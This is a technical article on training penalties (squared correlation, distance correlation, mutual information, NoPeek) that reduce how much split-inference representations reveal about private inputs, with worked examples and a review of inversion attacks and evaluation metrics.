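# Decorrelation and Mutual-Information Penalties for Hiding Inputs in Intermediate Neural Representations

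## How inputs leak from intermediate representations, and what a penalty is meant to do

Decorrelation and mutual-information penalties are extra terms in a neural network's loss function. Engineers add them during training so that the network's intermediate outputs carry less information about its inputs. They mainly use them in systems that split one network between two parties, usually a user's device and a company's server. The device has to send the intermediate output to the server, but the user would prefer to keep the input private.

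In split inference, the simplest such system, a device runs the first part of the network, the encoder, on an input $x$ and sends the result $z$, the representation, to a server that runs the rest. Split inference is also called collaborative inference, and $z$ is also called features, activations or "smashed data". *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) describes phones, cameras and drones as well suited to split inference because they have little computing power and the image never leaves the device.

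In an example from *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a bank lets customers approve a payment with their face. The phone photographs the customer, converts the photograph into a template, and sends only the template, which the bank uses to confirm who is paying. Although the bank never receives the photograph, it may still be able to generate a likeness of the customer from the template. Guo and colleagues tested three published schemes for making templates that are meant to hide the face, and generated new faces from the templates alone. Amazon's face-verification service accepted between 74.9% and 99.6% of the generated faces as the original person, depending on the scheme.

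Split learning divides the network during training as well. In the basic loop described in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025), the client computes $z$ and sends it to the server. The server finishes the forward pass, computes the loss, and sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, which the client uses to update the encoder. A U-shaped variant puts the last layers on the client too, so that the network's final output stays there with the input. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) gives the example of medical imaging, where anyone who obtains the intermediate outputs could approximate the patients' scans. It separates passive attackers, who only watch the traffic, from active ones, who tamper with training. Work on split inference mostly assumes a passive, "honest-but-curious" server, which *Position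 Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) defines as one that runs its part of the network correctly but tries to infer private information about the input.

Inputs leak because ordinary training does not penalise the encoder for keeping information the task does not need. Splitting the network at a deeper layer reduces the leak somewhat. In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) attacked ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at several split points. A separate classifier recognised the object in 71.3% of the reconstructed images when the split was in the first of the network's four stages, and in 36.8% when it was in the last. But a deeper split makes the device do more of the computation, which split inference was supposed to avoid.

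### Two ways to rebuild the input

Feature inversion means reconstructing a particular $x$ from its $z$. In a decoder attack, the attacker collects images of roughly the same kind as the victim's, such as public face photographs, runs each through the encoder, and keeps the pairs $(x_i, z_i)$. A second network $G$ then learns the reverse mapping by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert G(z_i)-x_i\rVert^2 .$$

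After that, $G$ turns any intercepted representation into an image in a single pass. The attacker never needs the encoder's weights and may not need many pairs. Ren and colleagues used 4,096 pairs, along with a pretrained image generator that supplied general knowledge of what pictures look like. When they cut the number of pairs to 128, recognition at the deepest split fell only from 36.8% to 27.7%.

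Many images can share a representation, and a plain decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs roughly their average, which is blurry wherever they differ. Perera and colleagues, like most recent attackers, avoid this well-known weakness with a generative model that draws one plausible image instead of averaging them all.

An optimisation attack needs no training pairs. The attacker starts from a trial image $x^{(0)}$, often pure noise, passes it through a copy of the encoder $f_e$, measures how far the output lies from the observed $z$, and adjusts the pixels to close the gap:

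$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \eta\,\nabla_x\!\left[\lVert f_e(x^{(k)})-z\rVert^2+\beta R(x^{(k)})\right].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $R$, weighted by $\beta$, penalises images that look unnatural. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The search is quick for small images and shallow encoders. In a Raspberry Pi prototype in *Predictive Rolling-Horizon Optimization for Commitment-Aware Model-Parallel Inference under Spatio-Temporal Edge Dynamics* (2026), recovering one 32-by-32-pixel image from the first layer took about 1.2 seconds. With deeper encoders, the search tends to get stuck in poor local solutions. In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) largely overcame this by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to steer the search towards natural pictures. They recovered high-quality images from deep layers of CLIP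 and DINOv2, two widely used vision models.

An attacker's options depend on what they know about the encoder. A white-box attacker has its architecture and weights and can therefore compute the gradient above. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and collect representations, which is enough to train a decoder. The gray-box attacker in *How Breakable Is Privacy* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) knows part of the architecture, such as that it began as a ResNet-18, but not the layers the defender added. Lei and colleagues also describe query-free attackers, who must first build a stand-in encoder from intercepted representations. White-box access is often realistic because, as they point out, many systems now use a frozen, publicly available encoder. It is safer for a defender to assume white-box access and an adaptive attacker who knows about the defence and trains against it.

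### Two problems under one name

Much of the literature calls feature inversion "model inversion", including work by Liu and colleagues and *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for a different problem, training-data inversion, which means recovering what a finished model's training examples looked like. The first such attack, in 2014, inferred patients' genetic markers from a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. To attack a face classifier, the attacker picks a name from the list of classes and adjusts an image until the classifier assigns it to that name with high confidence, without using any user's $z$. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* that some researchers consider the result only a representative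 sample of each class, not an actual training photograph.

Feature inversion exposes the service's current users, while training-data inversion exposes the people whose pictures were used to train the model. A penalty that helps one group may not help the other.

The penalties discussed here aim to hide the whole input, so that $z$ reveals as little as possible about $x$. Hiding a single attribute, such as gender, is a narrower goal that allows $z$ to reveal everything else. An attribute can still leak when the input cannot be reconstructed exactly. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), faces generated from incomplete face embeddings still revealed gender and race.

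### Judging a reconstruction

The simplest measure is the mean squared error between the original and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, taken over all $d$ pixel values:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{d}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 .$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses MSE on a logarithmic scale as $10\log_{10}(M^2/\mathrm{MSE})$ decibels, where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value. With pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 is 20 dB and an MSE of 0.001 is 30 dB. A defender wants high MSE and low PSNR. *Privacy Partitioning* (2018) points out that both measures treat every pixel as independent of its neighbours. A small shift or change of brightness can therefore increase the measured error more than the loss of a face does.

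The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images by their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}}+c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+c_2)},$$

with small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ to keep the ratio stable. The score is the average over windows, and identical images get 1. It registers lost texture and edges better than MSE does, but it has no notion of what the picture shows.

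The choice of metric can change how successful an attack appears. Ren and colleagues ran their attack on DINOv2 with and without its generative stage. PSNR barely changed (20.13 against 19.92 dB), and SSIM changed even less (0.621 against 0.619), but the share of images in which a classifier recognised the object rose from 9.2% to 42.8%. Among the variants Perera and colleagues compared, the one that started from the plain average image had the best PSNR but the worst score on each of the other four metrics. A defence shown only to lower PSNR may therefore stop little more than decoders that produce blurry images.

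Human judgement supports the suspicion. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) asked annotators whether they could recognise reconstructed images, and used the answers to rank 14 models by how much each leaked. They compared this ranking with those produced by automatic measures, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was only 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS, a newer measure that compares images through the internal features of a vision network. It was 0.70 when models were ranked by a good classifier's accuracy on the reconstructions, but only 0.50 with a weaker classifier. The images were reconstructed from gradients, not representations, so the exact figures may not carry over.

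That result favours the remaining measure, identity-recognition accuracy, which is the share of reconstructions that a separate recogniser assigns to the right person. This measure covers only identity, so it misses leaks of anything else in the picture, such as the room, the screen in the background or other people in the frame. It can also overstate a leak. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) gave a standard evaluation model reconstructions that did not look like the target person. The model accepted 89% of them, compared with 0.94% of ordinary photographs of other people. The attack had optimised its images to satisfy one classifier, and the evaluation model made similar mistakes because it was trained on the same data for the same task. Ho and colleagues studied training-data inversion, which consists entirely of this optimisation. The problem is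 less of a concern for the bank templates, because Guo and colleagues scored their reconstructed faces with commercial services that had no part in the attack. One of the three schemes in that study had defeated a conventional reconstruction network, which returned a decoy's face, but the template still contained the customer's identity.

### The penalised loss

Encryption could in principle settle the matter, since a server can compute on encrypted data, but Xia and colleagues judge the cost too high for large-scale use. A penalty does its work during training and adds nothing to the cost of running the network afterwards. In general form, with $f_s$ for the server's part of the network and $y$ for the correct answer, the loss is

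$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_s(z),y\big)+\lambda\,D(X,Z),\qquad z=f_e(x).$$

$X$ and $Z$ are random variables, and $x$ and $z$ are single values of them. $D$ measures statistical dependence and is estimated on each training batch. It can be squared correlation, distance correlation (used in NoPeek, the best-known defence of this type) or an estimate of mutual information. Only the encoder affects $D$, so in split learning the client can compute the penalty without sharing $x$ and add its gradient to the one the server returns.

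The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and concealment. At $\lambda=0$, training is ordinary. If $\lambda$ is very large, the loss is lowest when the encoder sends the same $z$ for every input, which hides everything about the input but gives the server nothing to base its prediction on. Useful values lie in between, where the encoder can discard unneeded detail before it starts to lose detail the task needs. Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1, while mutual information has no fixed upper limit, so values of $\lambda$ are not comparable between papers that use different penalties.

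### Independence, entropy and mutual information

$X$ and $Z$ are statistically independent if $p(x,z)=p(x)\,p(z)$ for every pair of values, so observing $z$ does not change the probability of $x$. Every $D$ is meant to bring $X$ and $Z$ closer to this condition. Mutual information measures dependence most completely, and a small example shows how.

Suppose the phone only ever sees four photographs, each equally likely: Ann with glasses, Ann without, Ben with, Ben without. Entropy is the average uncertainty about $X$,

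$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

which comes to 2 bits here, or two yes-or-no questions. Let the encoder send only the name. Someone who sees $z$ still does not know about the glasses, so the conditional entropy $H(X|Z)$, the average uncertainty that remains once $z$ is known, is 1 bit. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(X;Z)=H(X)-H(X|Z)=\sum_{x,z}p(x,z)\log_2\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)} .$$

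The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is zero exactly when $X$ and $Z$ are independent, and it equals 1 bit in the example. The glasses attribute, taken alone, is independent of $Z$, so the encoder has hidden that attribute perfectly, but it has hidden only half of the information in the input. An attacker who sees $Z$ can guess the photograph correctly half the time, compared with one time in four without $Z$.

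Now let the phone add noise, sending the wrong name in a quarter of cases. The mutual information between the photograph and this noisier message is $1-0.811\approx0.19$ bits, where 0.811 bits is the entropy of an event with probability one quarter. The attacker's success rate drops to three in eight. The fall in information is an instance of the data-processing inequality. If $\hat{X}$ comes from $Z$ without another look at $X$, a chain that Liu and colleagues write as $x\to z\to x^*$, then

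$$I(X;\hat{X})\le I(X;Z)\quad\text{and equivalently}\quad H(X|\hat{X})\ge H(X|Z).$$

No decoder, however large, can extract information that the representation does not contain. If the representation contains no information about whether Ann is wearing glasses, and a generative attack returns a sharp picture of her in glasses, the generator added them.

The same inequality limits what a penalty can achieve. The correct answer $Y$ reaches the server only through $X$ and then $Z$, so $I(X;Z)\ge I(Y;Z)$. If the server always answers correctly, $I(Y;Z)$ equals $H(Y)$, and no value of $\lambda$ can push $I(X;Z)$ below that without causing errors. For a camera that reports whether anyone is in the room, $H(Y)$ is at most one bit per frame, so a penalty could remove nearly everything in the image. A penalty can do much less for the bank, whose template has to distinguish each customer from everyone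 else. Guo and colleagues drew a recognisable face from that identity information alone. A penalty could remove the pose, lighting and background, but the bank's task requires the identity information, which the customer most wants to hide.

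## Squared correlation as a penalty

Squared correlation is the simplest dependence measure that can serve as $D$ in the penalised loss. It starts from the Pearson coefficient, which measures how closely two scalar variables, such as one pixel $X$ and one feature $Z$, follow a straight line:

$$\rho(X,Z)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Z},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_X)(Z-\mu_Z)\big].$$

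Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations over inputs, which engineers estimate from a batch of training images. The coefficient is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, $-1$ if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear trend. Without the division by $\sigma_X\sigma_Z$, an encoder could cut the covariance a hundredfold by multiplying every feature by 0.01, and an attacker could undo that with one multiplication.

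Training minimises the penalty, so a penalty on $\rho$ itself would push $\rho$ towards $-1$, where the attacker recovers the pixel by flipping a sign. Liu and colleagues give roughly this reason for squaring the coefficient in SiftFunnel, their defence for split inference. They also say squaring makes gradient descent smoother. An absolute value would also rule out negative penalties, but its slope jumps at $\rho = 0$, while the slope of $\rho^2$ shrinks gradually to zero.

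### What a linear decoder can recover

The square also has an exact meaning for an attacker. Suppose the attacker guesses the pixel with a linear decoder, $\hat{x}=a+bz$. The mean squared error is smallest at $b=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)/\sigma_Z^2$ and $a=\mu_X-b\mu_Z$, and substituting these values gives

$$\min_{a,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(X-a-bZ)^2\big]=\sigma_X^2\,(1-\rho^2).$$

So $\rho^2$ is the share of the pixel's variance that the best linear decoder recovers. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then at $\rho^2=0$ this decoder can do no better than guess the mean, for an error of 0.04 (14 dB). At $\rho^2=0.75$ the error is 0.01 (20 dB), and at $\rho^2=0.975$ it is 0.001 (30 dB).

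For a whole image with $d$ pixels and a representation with $m$ features, covariance matrices replace the single numbers. Write $\Sigma_{XZ}$ for the $d\times m$ matrix of covariances between pixels and features, $\Sigma_{ZX}$ for its transpose, and $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{ZZ}$ for the covariances within each group. The best linear decoder is $\hat{x}=\mu_X+\Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}(z-\mu_Z)$, and its total error is

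$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-\hat{X}\rVert^2=\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{XX}-\Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{ZX}\big),$$

where the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal. (If some features are exact linear combinations of others, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) Dividing the recovered part by $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{XX})$ gives $R^2$, the multivariate version of $\rho^2$. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) uses the same share to compare layers of neural networks, and notes that it is asymmetric. Privacy depends on how well $z$ predicts $x$, not on how well $x$ predicts $z$.

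If every entry of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero, the best linear attack returns the average image every time, and its error equals the total variance. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a chosen concept such as gender from a representation, proves a stronger result for class labels. The covariances between features and labels are all zero exactly when no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. The guarantee covers only linear attackers.

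$R^2$ itself is awkward to use as a training penalty. In one of Liu and colleagues' set-ups, the first block of ResNet-18 turns a 64-by-64 image into 262,144 numbers. A batch of 64 images has far fewer examples than features, so a linear decoder fitted to that batch would almost always reproduce it perfectly, whether or not it worked on new images. A simpler penalty averages the squared correlations over all pairs of pixels and features:

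$$D_{\text{corr}}=\frac{1}{dm}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\rho^2(X_i,Z_j).$$

That set-up has about 3.2 billion pairs, but we can compute the double sum without going through them one by one. Let $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Z}$ be matrices of the pixels and features, with one row per image and each column rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over the $n$ images in the batch. The double sum equals $\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{X}\tilde{X}^{\top}\tilde{Z}\tilde{Z}^{\top})/n^2$, which needs only two $n\times n$ tables of similarities between images. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) start from the unscaled version of this sum, which uses squared covariances, and replace the plain products with nonlinear similarities to get the kernel measure HSIC.

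Small batches inflate the score. Even if a pixel and a feature are independent, their squared correlation in a batch of $n$ images averages $1/(n-1)$, or about 0.016 for 64 images. A measured score near that level may therefore mean no linear dependence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns of the same small-sample bias in the usual estimate of HSIC.

### Zero correlation with exact recovery

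A score of exactly zero can also accompany a complete leak. Suppose a pixel $X$ takes four values with equal probability, and the encoder maps each to a different number:

| $x$ | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

Both variables have mean 0 and variance 2.5. Their covariance is

$$\tfrac14\big[(-2)(-1)+(-1)(2)+(1)(-2)+(2)(1)\big]=\tfrac14(2-2-2+2)=0 ,$$

so $\rho^2=0$, and the best linear decoder guesses 0 every time, with an error of 2.5. Yet each $z$ comes from only one $x$. An attacker with a four-row lookup table recovers the pixel exactly, and so does the formula $\hat{x}=(17z-5z^3)/6$. The mutual information is 2 bits, all the entropy $X$ has. Distance correlation, unlike squared correlation, is above zero here.

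The encoder in this example has only relabelled the pixel, and a penalty on correlation favours such relabellings. A linear encoder cannot satisfy the penalty and stay useful, because if $z=Wx$ has zero covariance with every pixel, then $z$ has zero variance and is the same for every input. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) contains a related case, in which the only linear map that removes all covariance with a second set of features turns every representation into zeros. A nonlinear encoder can do better on both parts of the loss by keeping the information in a form that is uncorrelated with the pixels. The server's layers are also nonlinear and can learn to decode this form, but so can an attacker's decoder. The four-point example shows only that such a solution exists, and experiments are needed to find out how often training reaches one.

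Research on concept erasure suggests that linear removal often leaves much of the information behind. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) review methods that use a linear projection to remove an attribute such as gender or race from text representations, and report that nonlinear predictors can still recover it. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), a defence based on a fixed kernel, which is an implicit set of nonlinear features, worked reasonably well against attackers using the same kernel, but attackers using other nonlinear predictors still recovered gender.

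The trace can also come back inside a network. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) tried to erase one property of each galaxy, how spread out its light is, from the representations of AION-1, a model trained on telescope data. After the first block, a linear predictor explained 90.3% of the variance in that property before LEACE was applied and none afterwards. One attention layer later, a linear predictor explained 90.9%, almost the same as in the untouched model. The erasure did some damage downstream, lowering the $R^2$ of a linear estimate of the galaxy's distance measure from 0.918 to 0.865. But an attacker who ran the erased representation through the model's next layer would be able to recover the property with a linear predictor.

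The comparison with a trained penalty is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues erased one number per galaxy from a finished model and checked the erasure on the average over all positions in the representation, so individual positions may have kept a linear trace of that number. A penalty acts on the whole encoder throughout training and could in principle remove more, but it could also cause the encoder to store more of the information in nonlinear form.

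If pixels and features were jointly Gaussian, zero correlation would imply that they are independent. Natural images are not Gaussian, and neither are the outputs of the common ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

### One pixel spread over many features

Averaging over pairs causes a different problem, which affects even linear attackers. Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ be independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose one pixel is spread evenly over them:

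$$X=\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,(Z_1+Z_2+\dots+Z_m).$$

The covariance of $X$ with each feature is $1/\sqrt{m}$, so each squared correlation is $1/m$, and so is their average. With 1,024 features the score is below 0.001. The attacker can still recover the pixel exactly by adding up the features and dividing by $\sqrt{m}$.

An encoder can get this score without mixing anything. If an image had $m$ independent pixels and the phone sent it unchanged, each pixel would have a squared correlation of 1 with its own copy and 0 with the other $m-1$ features, so the average would again be $1/m$. In real images neighbouring pixels resemble each other, which raises the score, but it still depends heavily on how many features share the information. A score of 0.01 can mean very different things for a representation with ten features and one with ten thousand. This dilution matters less during training, because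 a larger $\lambda$ can compensate for it, but it makes a low average unreliable as evidence of protection.

Zhang and colleagues found information distributed in this way in AION-1. The first block has twelve attention heads, which are components that work in parallel. A linear predictor using the best single head explained 76.7% of the variance in a galaxy's spread, one using the other eleven explained 77.1%, and one using all twelve explained 89.1%. Testing heads one at a time would have understated how much information the block contained, and removing the best head would have left most of that information.

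Adding up the squared correlations for a pixel, rather than averaging them, fixes the example, since $m\times 1/m=1$. The sum equals $R^2$ whenever the features are uncorrelated with one another. When they are correlated, it can be badly wrong. Suppose one feature is $X+N$, where $N$ is an unrelated quantity with 99 times the variance of $X$, and another feature is $N$ alone. The squared correlations with $X$ are 0.01 and 0, which add up to 0.01, but subtracting one feature from the other gives $X$ exactly. The general formula is

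$$R^2=r^{\top}P^{-1}r,$$

where $r$ lists the pixel's correlations with the features and $P$ holds the features' correlations with one another. Any score built only from $r$ can miss a perfect linear leak.

### Decorrelating features from one another

A penalty on the entries of $P$ is a different kind of penalty from one on $r$, although people call both "decorrelation". It makes features less alike, and the input does not appear in it. The Pearson term in SiftFunnel shows how easily the two can be confused. Liu and colleagues describe it as acting between $x$ and $z$, but their printed formula compares the channels of $z$, the separate grids of numbers that a convolutional layer outputs. For $C$ channels, each with $H\times W$ positions, it is the average squared correlation over all pairs of channels $a$ and $b$:

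$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pearson}}=\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{a,b=1}^{C}\rho_{ab}^2,\qquad \rho_{ab}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{HW}\frac{(z_{a,i}-\mu_a)(z_{b,i}-\mu_b)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_b} .$$

The double sum includes each channel paired with itself, and these $C$ pairs always contribute 1 each, so the term cannot fall below $1/C$. This constant does not affect the gradient. SiftFunnel narrows the encoder's output to two channels in some configurations and to more than ten in others. With two channels the formula reduces to $\tfrac12(1+\rho_{12}^2)$, where $\rho_{12}$ is the correlation between them. The term would be at its minimum of 0.5 if one channel were a greyscale copy of the photograph and the other a pattern uncorrelated with it, and at its maximum of 1 if both channels held the same meaningless noise.

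The formula also takes its means over positions within one image, whereas an attacker exploits how $z$ changes between images. These criticisms apply only to the printed formula, because the code that Liu and colleagues released may compute something different. Their results show some benefit from the term. On small photographs of objects and animals, removing the term from the full defence lowered a decoder attack's mean squared error from 0.279 to 0.049. But removing the attention blocks, which don't measure correlation, lowered the error almost as much, to 0.053, so the comparison is weak evidence that the Pearson term reduces dependence on the input.

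Researchers had used feature-to-feature penalties long before, for purposes unrelated to privacy. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, proposed DeCov, which penalises the covariances $C_{ij}$ between different units of one layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeCov}}=\tfrac12\Big(\lVert C\rVert_F^2-\lVert\mathrm{diag}(C)\rVert_2^2\Big)=\tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2 .$$

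They subtracted the diagonal because it holds each unit's own variance, which they had no reason to shrink. They wanted to reduce overfitting by stopping units from duplicating one another. In a test on pairs of side-by-side handwritten digits, with a misleading link between the two digits in the training data, DeCov raised accuracy on the right-hand digit from 96.75% to 97.99%.

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, used decorrelation to make a representation carry more usable information about an image, whereas a privacy penalty should make it carry less. They distorted each image in two random ways, by cropping, blurring or changing its colours, and computed the correlation $\mathcal{C}_{ij}$ between feature $i$ of one version and feature $j$ of the other. Training pushed every $\mathcal{C}_{ii}$ towards 1, so that each feature stayed consistent despite the distortions,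 and every other $\mathcal{C}_{ij}$ towards 0, so that features did not repeat each other. A simple classifier using the features reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 57.3% when the features were trained without the decorrelation term.

A calculation shows when this would harm privacy. Suppose the encoder computes two Gaussian features, each with variance 1, and the phone adds independent noise of variance 0.01 to each before sending them. If the features are identical, $I(X;Z)=\tfrac12\log_2 201\approx 3.83$ bits. If training decorrelates them and keeps their variances at 1, as normalisation layers tend to do, the mutual information rises to $\log_2 101\approx 6.66$ bits, because the second feature now carries new information. If the encoder instead drops the duplicate, the mutual information falls only half a bit, to 3.33 bits, because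 the attacker can no longer average two noisy copies. Without noise, dropping an exact duplicate would not reduce the information at all.

DeCov does not hold the feature variances constant, and Cogswell and colleagues point out that setting all the layer's weights to zero would minimise it. With a large enough coefficient, it might remove information by shrinking features, but the task loss counteracts this, and the penalty does not target the features that reveal most about the input. Decorrelating features from one another is more clearly useful alongside a penalty on the correlations between pixels and features. Once the features are uncorrelated, the squared correlations for each pixel add up to exactly the share of its variance that a linear decoder can recover, so leaks like the one through $X+N$ and $N$ show up in the score.

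## Distance correlation and its kernel relatives

Distance correlation gives the four-point encoder a score well above zero because it compares distances between images with distances between their representations. If pairs of images that are unusually far apart tend to have representations that are also unusually far apart, then $Z$ depends on $X$, whether or not the relationship is linear. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) proposed it as a general test of independence. It works on two vectors of any dimensions, so a single number covers all $d$ pixels and all $m$ features without averaging over pixel-feature pairs.

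For a batch of $n$ images, the calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between every two images and between every two representations: $a_{kl}=\lVert x_k-x_l\rVert$ and $b_{kl}=\lVert z_k-z_l\rVert$.
2. Centre both tables. From each entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table: $A_{kl}=a_{kl}-\bar a_{k\cdot}-\bar a_{\cdot l}+\bar a_{\cdot\cdot}$, and likewise $B_{kl}$ from $b_{kl}$.
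3. Multiply matching entries and average them, which gives the squared distance covariance: $\mathcal{V}_n^2(X,Z)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l}A_{kl}B_{kl}$.
4. Normalise by the same quantity computed for each table with itself:

$$\mathcal{R}_n^2(X,Z)=\frac{\mathcal{V}_n^2(X,Z)}{\sqrt{\mathcal{V}_n^2(X,X)\,\mathcal{V}_n^2(Z,Z)}} .$$

The distance correlation $\mathcal{R}_n$ is the square root of this ratio. Step 2 centres the distances because they are never negative, so without centring their average product would be positive for any data. After centring, a positive entry means that two images are further apart than their usual distances from the rest of the batch would suggest.

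Take the four points again, $x=-2,-1,1,2$ with $z=-1,2,-2,1$. The first and last values of $x$ are 4 apart. Their row means are both 2 and the mean of the whole table is 1.75, so the centred entry is $4-2-2+1.75=1.75$. The full centred tables are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-2.25&-0.75&1.25&1.75\\-0.75&-1.25&0.75&1.25\\1.25&0.75&-1.25&-0.75\\1.75&1.25&-0.75&-2.25\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}-1.25&1.25&-0.75&0.75\\1.25&-2.25&1.75&-0.75\\-0.75&1.75&-2.25&1.25\\0.75&-0.75&1.25&-1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

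The sixteen products of matching entries add up to 9, and the squares in each table add up to 29. So $\mathcal{R}_n^2=9/29\approx0.31$ and $\mathcal{R}_n\approx0.56$, whereas the squared correlation was exactly zero.

The attacker with the lookup table still recovers this pixel perfectly, so a score of 0.31 can accompany a complete leak. Unlike $\rho^2$, the squared distance correlation is not the share of the variance that some decoder recovers. Székely and colleagues prove that a batch scores 1 only if some combination of shifting, uniform rescaling, rotation and reflection turns the images into the representations. Any other encoder scores below 1, including many that an attacker could reverse.

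These invariances help the defender in one respect, because an encoder cannot lower the score by rescaling its features or applying a rotation in pixel space. Such a rotation mixes all the pixels together and may look like noise to a person, but it leaves every distance unchanged. Vepakomma, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing leakage in distributed deep learning for sensitive health data*, give this as one reason for using distance correlation on images.

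### What a score of zero guarantees

The batch score estimates a property of the whole distribution of images. Let $(X,Z)$, $(X',Z')$ and $(X'',Z'')$ be three independent draws of an image and its representation. The squared distance covariance of the population is

$$\mathcal{V}^2(X,Z)=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert\lVert Z-Z'\rVert+\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z-Z'\rVert-2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert\lVert Z-Z''\rVert .$$

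If $X$ and $Z$ are independent, each of the three expectations equals the mean distance between images times the mean distance between representations, so the terms cancel and $\mathcal{R}(X,Z)=0$. Székely and colleagues prove the more useful converse, that $\mathcal{R}(X,Z)=0$ implies independence if $\mathbb{E}\lVert X\rVert$ and $\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert$ are finite. Both are finite here because pixel values have a fixed range and an ordinary encoder turns bounded inputs into bounded outputs.

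Their proof rests on a second formula for the same quantity. The characteristic function of a random vector, $f_X(t)=\mathbb{E}\,e^{i\langle t,X\rangle}$, determines its distribution completely, and $X$ and $Z$ are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function is the product of the separate ones. Distance covariance measures how far this is from being true:

$$\mathcal{V}^2(X,Z)=\int\big|f_{X,Z}(t,s)-f_X(t)f_Z(s)\big|^2\,w(t,s)\,dt\,ds,\qquad w(t,s)\propto\frac{1}{\lVert t\rVert^{1+d}\,\lVert s\rVert^{1+m}} .$$

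The weight $w$ is positive everywhere, so the integral is zero only if the two functions agree. *A Basic Treatment of the Distance Covariance* (2022) restates the theorem for readers without advanced training in statistics.

The guarantee holds only when the population distance correlation is exactly zero, which no useful encoder achieves. It does not bound how much an attacker can recover when the distance correlation is 0.1 or 0.3.

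### NoPeek

Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, turned the measure into a training penalty for split learning. Their loss for a classifier is

$$\alpha_1\,\mathrm{DCOR}(X,Z)+\alpha_2\,\mathrm{CCE}(Y_{\text{true}},Y),$$

where CCE is categorical cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, $Y_{\text{true}}$ holds the correct labels and $Y$ the predicted ones. Only the ratio of the weights affects the balance, so $\alpha_1/\alpha_2$ is the penalty weight $\lambda$. The method changes nothing else about the network. It also needs no second network trained as an opponent, unlike defences that train an encoder against a simulated attacker.

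The penalty goes on the layer whose output leaves the device. Vepakomma and colleagues chose the first block in the second stage of ResNet-18 for small photographs of objects, and the last block of that stage for faces. They advise setting the penalty's weight to suit the layer. Ordinary training already lowers distance correlation in deeper layers, so a deep split starts from a lower score. A fully connected layer, where every output can depend on every input, reaches a low score more easily than a convolutional layer, which works on small neighbourhoods and tends to preserve the picture's layout. The same loss can protect a single attribute, such as race, if that attribute replaces $X$.

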